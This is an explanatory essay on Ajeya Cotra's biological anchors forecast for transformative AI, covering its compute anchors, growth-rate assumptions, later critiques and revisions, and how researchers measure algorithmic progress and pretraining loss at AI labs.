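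Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra used six biological anchors, which are guesses based on quantities in biology. Three of them assume a neural network of a familiar kind that is roughly as powerful as a brain. She took 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. From the usual ratio of computation to weights in existing networks, she then estimated that such a network would have about 3e14 weights. Larger networks also need more examples to learn from, so her formula for the training compute is

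F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8,

where F is the running compute in FLOP/s, P is the number of weights, and H is the number of seconds of experience in each example. The last two terms together give the number of examples.

Suppose a lab wants a network that can pick up an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person can. Cotra guessed that the network would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and she gave it 3e9 weights and 1e11 FLOP/s. By her formula, the lab needs about 65 billion hour-long examples. Training on them would take 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on it.

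The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets P to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched for a compact set of instructions for growing a brain, not for the strength of every synapse. Cotra was skeptical because nobody knows how to design a network that grows from such a small set of instructions. The same reasoning also implies that the network that learns video games would have cost only two or three million dollars, but several groups had tried to build something like it and failed.

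For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that 1e21 creatures were alive at any time, that each performed 1e4 FLOP/s, about as much as a tiny worm, and that this continued for 1e16 seconds, which gives a total of 1e41 FLOP. By this estimate, evolution used as much computation every hundredth of a second as it took to train AlphaStar (1e23 FLOP). *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, converts it at the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation, and gets an upper bound of 2e40 FLOP. The factor of five between the two figures hardly matters, since the anchor is very loose.

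The table gives the probability she assigned to each anchor and her median for that anchor. The last column compares the median with 2.4e27 FLOP, a high estimate for training a model the size of Claude Mythos. AI companies no longer publish compute figures for their largest training runs.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | Probability | Compared with a run of 2.4e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
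| Human lifetime, adjusted | 1e28 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| Neural network, short tasks | 1e31 | 20% | 4,000 times |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 1 million times |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3e34 | 30% | 12 million times |
| Neural network, long tasks | 1e38 | 15% | 40 billion times |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 40 trillion times |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

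The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so this comparison may make them look further off than they are. If better methods have cut the requirement to a third every year since then, six years of progress have reduced it by a factor of about 700. A run of 2.4e27 FLOP in 2026 would then be equivalent to 1.7e30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is well beyond the lifetime anchor and about a sixth of the anchor for short tasks.

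Cotra's probabilities are nearly symmetrical around the anchor for medium tasks. She gives a total of 35% to the three anchors below it, and the same to the two above it plus the chance that no anchor is enough. Her overall median is therefore close to the median from the medium anchor alone. The evolution and genome anchors, which attracted much of the ridicule, barely affected the result.

### How long a task the network must practice

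The three neural-network anchors differ only in H, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience the network needs during training before it is possible to measure whether it did better or worse. Her short tasks last about 32 seconds, the medium ones about nine hours and the long ones about a year. Each step up multiplies the requirement by 1,000 or more, and she called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

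Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses essay writing to illustrate how the length of a task affects training compute. If a network has to write a whole essay before it gets any feedback, a million attempts take a lot of compute. If it can learn to write a good next sentence, which takes much less compute, it can produce an essay by repeating that skill. The compute needed to train a network for research or management depends on whether those tasks also break down into short steps.

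Cotra argues that training human-level AI may require long tasks, because such an AI must learn new skills efficiently and ordinary training is very inefficient. A lab might have to train the ability to learn, by judging networks on how well they master something over months. Evolution seems to have done this with animals over whole generations. But she also gives several reasons why long tasks might be avoidable. People can reward a sensible first move without waiting years for the outcome, a network can chain short steps of reasoning together, and the part of a skill that takes a long time to test may be very simple.

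The compute requirement depends heavily on the mix of short and long tasks. Suppose examples come in lengths of one second, ten seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds. If 80% of the examples are of the shortest length, 80% of the rest are of the next length, and so on, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each step, the average is 4.4 years, and the compute requirement is about 150,000 times larger.

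Events since 2020 favor the view that AI can be trained mostly on short tasks. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next token, which is about as short as a task can be. They later practice longer problems, but nobody trains them on billions of year-long projects. They can still work on engineering problems for days, and with a suitable harness they can finish unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people.

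In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander draws the opposite conclusion. He considers the anchor for short tasks ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, according to METR's measurements, yet it isn't human-level. But METR measures how long a person would need for the tasks an AI can complete, whereas H is the length of the examples used to train the AI. Cotra's anchor for short tasks describes a network that trains on short examples and then succeeds at long projects. Training runs also probably haven't reached 1e31 FLOP yet, even after allowing for better methods, so the anchor can't have failed.

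### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's lowest anchor starts from the learning that one person does. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, then 30 years of life, or about 1e9 seconds, come to

1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP.

Buying 1e24 FLOP of compute would have cost about $10 million in 2020. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much compute without producing human-level AI, so 1e24 FLOP was not enough with the methods labs had in 2022.

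Cotra had expected this, and multiplied the figure by 1,000. One reason was that GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Another was that babies are probably born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She also drew on a rough comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that manufacturing something typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart. Finally, she ruled out values below 1e23 FLOP, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI and made a fortune. She also gave less probability to values from 1e23 to 1e27, and these changes raised the median from 1e27 to 1e28.

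Byrnes disputes most of this in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He supposes that the brain's learning algorithm is still undiscovered. If he is right, no company can profit from it yet, so we can't infer how much compute it would need from the absence of human-level AI. The amount of text GPT-3 was trained on is also irrelevant to that estimate.

Byrnes also thinks Cotra penalizes machines twice for inefficiency. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, a computer that performs 1e15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying that by another 1,000 because human artifacts are generally inefficient would give an absurd 200 megawatts. He argues that a figure in FLOP already describes a computer, so it doesn't need that correction.

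Given his assumptions, he estimated a more than 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and thought large, reliable systems might follow within ten years of the discovery.

Byrnes is right about the argument from companies' profits, and Cotra's factor of 1,000 is reasonable for the methods she had in mind. So the 5% she gave this anchor is a judgment about whether someone will find a much better algorithm. Trends in hardware and spending aren't evidence about that, and if Byrnes is right, enough hardware already exists.

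### Twenty years or several hundred million

Training a human engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as running one for a year. In Karnofsky's estimate for AI, the ratio is several hundred million, which is seven orders of magnitude higher. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes had no good explanation for this gap.

The ratio measures the length of training in years of experience, which explains most of the mystery. Learning and working use the same brain or network, so its size cancels when we divide the compute for training by the compute for a year of work. For a 20-year-old engineer, the ratio is 20. Cotra's network runs on 1e16 FLOP/s and uses about 3e23 FLOP in a year, so her 1e31 FLOP for short tasks represent 30 million years of experience, and her 3e34 for medium tasks represent 100 billion. Karnofsky's figure falls between them.

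Language models built since then have a much lower ratio of training compute to running compute. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. A model that learned from 40 trillion tokens and runs at ten tokens a second, roughly human speed, would take about 380,000 years to use as much compute as its training did. That is about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, mainly because today's networks have far fewer weights than Cotra's hypothetical one, so they need fewer examples, and because each example is a single token rather than half a minute of experience.

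A ratio of 380,000 is still about 20,000 times the human ratio. This part of the gap reflects the well-known fact that models need far more text than children do.

### The formula for the date

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(annual growth).

In 2020 the largest training runs used about 1e23 FLOP. Suppose human-level AI needs 1e35 FLOP with that year's methods, a little more than Cotra's medium anchor. The required amount is then 1e12 times the available amount. Alexander reports that Cotra's forecast assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, at which rate closing the gap takes log(1e12) ÷ log(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years, which gives a date of 2042. He compares this with Epoch AI data showing that effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 12 years and a date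 of 2032.

The same calculation works for every anchor.

| Anchor | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but the dates span only 23 years at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one, because exponential growth turns huge differences in compute into modest differences in time. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier review, Alexander was uneasy that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050 even though her numbers were mostly made up. This agreement comes from the formula itself, so it doesn't show that any of the anchors is right, though optimists could take it as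 a sign that her estimates had merit.

A forecaster who uses this method should worry more about the growth rate than about the anchor. If human-level AI needed 1e7 times less compute than expected, it would arrive 13 years earlier at the slower growth rate and seven years earlier at the faster one. A threefold error in the growth rate moves the date for 1e35 FLOP by ten years.

### What constant growth hides

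Growth of 10.7 times a year comes from using 3.6 times as much physical compute each year, with methods that become three times as efficient. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also the total growth that Cotra expected.) Physical compute grows partly because chips get cheaper but mostly because budgets get larger, and budgets can't grow at this rate forever.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. If that amount doubles every two and a half years, the training run that reaches the equivalent of 1e35 FLOP in 2032 costs about $120 billion, which a few companies might pay. The run that reaches the evolution anchor in 2037 costs about $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The last rows of the table are therefore unrealistic unless something else speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s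 or genome sequencing grew in its best years. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, and companies won't keep extending them if better chips and methods appear while they wait.

Cotra did allow for a slowdown. In her forecast, spending on the largest run rises to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of GDP. The price of compute halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the requirement every two to three years. From 2025 on, these rates multiply to only about 2.5 times a year. By this rough reckoning, effective compute reaches 1e35 FLOP in 2045, three years later than with constant growth of 3.6. Her full model, which covers a wide range of requirements and further limits on growth, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Karnofsky's summary puts the median at 2055.)

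Growth could also speed up, because AI can help with the research that improves AI. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this to Cotra's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His model starts with AI that can do a small share of the tasks in the economy. As the share rises, companies invest more, and AI does more of the chip design and the work on better methods, so effective compute grows faster. He defined AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals, and estimated that it would need 1e4 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, that increase would take ten years. In his model, AI's help shortens this to about three.

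A single growth rate also makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Cotra used wide ranges for the requirement, but fixed values for how fast prices fall and methods improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized this at the time and correctly guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. A forecaster in 2020 who thought annual growth of 3.6x and 10.7x equally likely would have given even odds to 2032 and 2042, even if they were certain that the requirement was 1e35 FLOP. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones most forecasters now consider likely.

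In 2022, Alexander tested the forecast by changing its assumptions. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth and a slower fall in prices. He also halved the time methods take to improve, to a year and a half. The median moved only from 2052 to 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of them made the date later and others made it earlier, so they partly canceled out. Changing only the rate at which methods improve would have given him a better chance of noticing how much the forecast depended on it.

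### How the forecasts have fared

Revisions have moved the dates earlier. In 2022 Cotra changed her own median to 2040. Davidson's model gave 2043 in 2023, and in 2025 John Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's and got 2030.

Alexander blames the error mainly on Cotra's estimate of how quickly methods would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became 200% more efficient. She had based her figure mostly on one study of programs that recognize images, and had warned that she had researched this part of the forecast least. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

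The formula supports him. If growth of 3.6 times a year includes a factor of 1.3 for better methods, physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. With the correct factor of 3 for methods, growth becomes 8.3 times a year, and the date for 1e35 FLOP moves from 2042 to 2033. If we keep the factor of 1.3 for methods and correct only the physical compute, growth becomes 4.7 times a year, and the date moves to 2038.

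Alexander's account slightly oversimplifies the last step. Faster growth alone moves the date in Davidson's model only to about 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires a guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do. If they could automate 2.5% of it, they were further along than Davidson had thought, and the requirement for full automation falls from about 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Nobody has measured that percentage well, so we can check the recalculation's corrected growth rate but mostly can't check its corrected compute requirement.

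Alexander adds that 2030 matches what forecasters now expect, but this is weak support, since many of them have read the same data and know about these models. Cotra deserves credit for expecting steady progress from more compute when many researchers didn't. The main test of her method, though, is whether human-level AI appears when effective compute reaches roughly the amount she estimated.

### Yudkowsky's and Nostalgebraist's objections

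Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He saw no reason to infer the compute a quite different machine needs from the compute used by brains or evolution. Alexander's 2022 review illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to estimate when people will build spaceships. He notices that the Moon travels through space, so he extends the trend in ship size until ships are as big as the Moon.

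Yudkowsky also expected a change of method too large to count as a gain in efficiency. An engineer in 1900 couldn't have built a working airplane with more money, because nobody knew how, but by 1920 building one was routine. Yudkowsky thought a similar change would happen in AI before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would look for something better if it didn't. He once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

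Yudkowsky looks much closer than Cotra on the date, but Alexander thinks events have favored Cotra on the mechanism, because the systems of 2026 are still neural networks that improve fairly predictably with effective compute. The closest thing to a break from this pattern came in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before they answer. Alexander considers this too small to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind.

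However, effective compute includes every improvement in methods, whatever its cause, so the curve could stay smooth even if the ideas behind it changed completely. Reasoning models, which use a new kind of training and far more compute on each answer, made possible much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Someone in 2020 who knew only how to build a larger GPT-3 would not have achieved this by spending more. Still, many research groups reproduced the idea within months, so it was much easier than inventing the airplane, and it didn't make compute less important.

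Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors themselves remains open. Cotra's forecast can be badly wrong about the compute requirement and still give a reasonable date, so a reasonable date from the corrected model wouldn't prove that brains are a good guide to how much compute AI needs.

The writer Nostalgebraist complained instead that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even the amount needed to repeat evolution eventually becomes affordable, and the model's other details hardly matter.

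Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 35–60% a year, which accounts for only an eighth to a fifth of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes mainly from bigger budgets and better methods. Human-level AI may well arrive before it matters whether Moore's law continues. If it doesn't, the objection that Moore's law may end becomes much stronger, because chip prices and methods will have to supply nearly all the growth once budgets stop rising.

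Nostalgebraist was right about the more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its maker has barely looked into. His second example was Cotra's estimate of how fast methods improve. He mentioned it almost in passing, as another reason to distrust her dates, but it caused the largest error in them.

### Forecasts from 2026

The newest forecasts based on compute mostly don't rely on biology. The AI Futures Project's model still projects effective compute, but it bases the requirement on what AI can already do. Its forecasters start with METR's record of the length of tasks AI can complete and how quickly that length has grown. They guess how long a task AI would have to complete to replace a company's programmers, then work out how much effective compute that would take. The model then allows for slower growth in compute when money or chips run short, and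 for faster progress as AI takes over more of the research.

This has a clear advantage over the anchors, because forecasters can check the early part of the curve every few months. But they have to guess the required task length instead of guessing about the brain, and the new guess is nearly as uncertain. A system that can finish any well-defined month-long task may still be poor at choosing which task to do.

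The model's results have also changed more than its careful method would lead readers to expect. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, expected coding to be fully automated around the middle of 2032. By November 2026, he and his colleagues expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, a harder milestone. Older models that base their compute requirement on the brain have changed less. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its standard settings.

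If Lifland's group is right, Cotra also greatly overestimated the compute needed for human-level AI. At the present rate of growth, the largest training runs of 2027 will be equivalent to roughly 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is her anchor for short tasks, to which she gave 20% weight, and it is 3,000 times less than her central estimate. If human-level AI instead arrives in the early 2030s, her central estimate was about right and she was wrong only about the growth rate.

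## Measuring how fast software improves

Forecasters can roughly measure the hardware part of effective compute by counting chips and dollars. The contribution of better methods is harder to measure, and underestimating it was Cotra's largest error.

Researchers usually measure software progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much training compute the best methods of different years need to reach it. If the methods of 2020 need 1e23 FLOP and those of 2023 need 4e21 FLOP, software efficiency has improved by a factor of 25 in three years, or about 2.9 per year (the cube root of 25).

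### Image recognition, scheduling and chess

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in deep learning. AlexNet's top five predictions include the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in its ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks and measured how much compute each needed to match that score. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years, so the cost of matching AlexNet's score fell by a factor of nearly 500.

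A network can save compute by needing fewer passes through the training photographs or by doing less work in each pass. GoogleNet, from 2014, did 2.6 times as much work per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and did half as much work in each.

The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes and gained another 0.3 points in the rest. If its makers had stopped after 62, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the training steps shrink over time, and this alone often made a network's measured efficiency two to four times higher without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

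The measured rate of software progress also depends on whether one counts FLOP or dollars. The FLOP needed to reach a harder ImageNet score fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The dollar figure includes cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip. A forecaster who used 184 as the software gain and then added the falling price of chips would count part of the hardware gain twice.

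Software can improve this quickly outside machine learning too. Bixby, the head of the software company Gurobi, timed successive programs on 1,892 practical optimization problems and found that their speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law. He had a commercial reason to show progress. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with a larger measured gain.

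Progress in chess was slower. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post, a modern version of Stockfish plays at the same level on a 486 processor from 1994. The post estimates the gain from better chess programs at about two orders of magnitude in compute, or ten years of hardware progress. If that gain took 20 years, it averaged a factor of only about 1.26 a year.

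The chess result concerns the compute used to run a program, whereas A(t) in the formula for effective compute concerns training. People wrote most of the chess knowledge into those programs, so there was little training to make more efficient. The comparison is better evidence that old hardware can do much more than it did with its first programs. This also depends on the kind of program, since the post finds that neural chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do.

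### The estimate of threefold a year

Because retraining every important language model of the past decade would be very expensive, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results from 103 transformers and 127 other networks. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from a network's size, its training data and the methods available at the time. From this they calculated that newer methods had reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 20,000 over nine years, or a factor of three a year.

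This work is the source of the "threefold a year" in many forecasts, but the figure is imprecise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same work as finding a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. The paper also cites a 2025 argument by Whitfill that the estimate is too high because the developers with the best methods also tended to use the most compute. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would leave a factor of 2.0 a year.

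### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, but couldn't account for most of it. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including those from replacing an older design with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold gain. The measured gain from the combined changes was only 7.9-fold, because some improvements fix the same problem. Even with a generous allowance for inventions they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100-fold.

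The older design was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context window. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the amounts of compute labs used in 2017, the ratio would be about 77.

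The transformer's advantage therefore increases with the size of the training run, so experiments on small networks miss most of it. Ho's team had credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain. Gundlach's team extended their curves to 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The change to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between network size and training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6.

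The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. But the direction of the effect is well supported, and it means that the yearly rate of software progress depends on the baseline. Suppose that nobody invents anything after the transformer, that its advantage over the LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.1-fold each year. Software then improves by 53% a year relative to the LSTM, but doesn't improve relative to the first transformer.

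Forecasts that multiply C(t) by A(t) treat compute and methods as independent. If much of A comes from using known methods at larger scale, a company that stops buying more compute will also see its measured software progress slow. A forecast that lets C level off in 2030 but keeps A growing threefold a year would then be too optimistic.

Davidson, who built the model in which AI helps with its own development, thinks this effect is real but small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that AI companies have no reason to compare their new models with an LSTM. He guesses that they compare each model with the previous year's methods. He gives the following example, with invented numbers.

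1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3e25.
2. From the 2025 scaling curve, it calculates that the old methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model. The apparent gain is 1e26 ÷ 3e25, or about 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of scale, it trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5e25 to match that one, so the gain is 2.5.

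Compute grows only threefold between the two models, so scale can't inflate the result much. That is a good reason not to discard the usual estimates because of the LSTM. But the difference between the two rates compounds. Improving 3.3-fold a year for six years gives a total gain of about 1,300-fold, while 2.5-fold a year gives about 240-fold. Davidson doesn't know how companies do the calculation either, and he asks them to publish both versions.

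### Better text or better networks

A lab can also improve its methods by choosing better text to train on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better text from that of changes to the network. They took one openly published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe on 2025 text, with up to 1e19 FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

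With a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a good recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. Together they give a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Better text alone would give 1.5 a year, and better recipes alone 1.2. Hernandez and Brown also found a factor of 44, by coincidence, but over seven years.

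The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. This filtering probably helps a small network more than a large one, because a small network has little capacity to spare for low-quality text. GPT-4's training used about two million times as much compute as the largest runs here. Patel and Han note that at that scale a lab may prefer more text to cleaner text.

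They also warn against concluding that work on the networks hardly mattered. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, a benefit that a test at 1e19 FLOP can't detect. Gundlach's team found the same limitation in small experiments. Using multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the gains from better training text, since a filter that selects educational pages will help more with quiz questions than with predicting arbitrary text.

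Gains from data may be harder to sustain than gains from design, because the supply of internet text is limited and filtering can improve it only so much. Text written by models may extend the supply, but the experiment didn't test this.

Labs also differ greatly in how efficiently they train models in any given year. The company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a factor of 50 is about three and a half years of progress. Part of the gap may arise because companies often train a smaller network on far more text than is best for its training budget, to make the model cheaper to run. This makes the model look inefficient when only training compute is compared.

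### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate progress inside the leading companies from the models they released. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models, before any later training. Pachocki proposed that labs use this number to compare their systems and set shared safety standards.

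The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For the last word, the relevant probability is the one the model assigns to "chocolate" when given "I really like". If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.8 and the next 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.22 and 1.61, and their average is 0.92.

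overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

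*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, where Cotra now works, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the lines, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

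OpenAI's chart doesn't establish that software is improving seven times as fast. It shows dates but no compute, an omission Raschka regrets, so a lower loss could come from a bigger training run, better methods or better text. Outsiders also can't convert loss into compute with a general formula. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion training tokens is only about 0.06 above the lowest possible loss, so even infinite compute couldn't lower its loss by 0.156. Loss on OpenAI's code must follow a different curve, and only OpenAI has the data to draw it.

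The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 18. Over 20 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 18 longer tokens, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. A change like this in 2024 could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old trend look too flat, but it couldn't by itself produce a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

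### Why the loss began to fall faster

The least exciting explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made most of its progress by training models to reason. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could combine the accumulated improvements and use the larger machines it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for another large run.

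If so, an average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the latest slope. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of 0.043 a year. That is twice the rate of the flat years but just over a quarter of the rate since February.

The other main explanation is that AI has started to speed up the research. Models write most of the leading labs' code, and searching for better training text or settings takes many experiments that a model can run by itself. If this is the cause, the steep part of the curve may continue or get steeper. The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but much of the unpublished evidence behind it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

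Anthropic's loss curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), helps show whether AI help or a backlog caused the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The companies use different text, so the sizes of the falls aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves are. Anthropic's researchers had plenty of help from AI, so if that help were the main cause, their curve should bend about as sharply as OpenAI's. A backlog would cause a sharp bend only at the company that had one. A backlog therefore probably explains most of OpenAI's bend, though AI could still have caused a smaller speedup at both companies.

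The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, gives a different history. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that progress on this index roughly doubled in speed once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but it could be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. This possibility is a good reason for caution about METR's assessment, but it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because pretraining comes before reasoning training.

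Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend while ECI and METR's own index stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reason, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much they relied on this rather than on a better base model.

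Even the capability measures give conflicting results. The only index in which Epoch AI found no acceleration gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Some of the apparent progress on the other indices may therefore depend on letting models try many times and use tools, which takes extra compute when the models run.

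### Gains that may not transfer

Byrnes thinks improvements like these are specific to language models and irrelevant to how much compute his undiscovered algorithm would need. A better filter for web pages won't help a system that learns mainly from its own experience, and the best ratio of weights to tokens for a transformer may not suit other systems.

The evidence on scale largely supports him. If the measured rate of progress can be 53% a year compared with one older network and zero compared with another, it isn't a property of AI software in general. Some improvements would probably carry over, such as ways to keep large training runs stable or use chips efficiently, but they didn't produce most of the measured gain.

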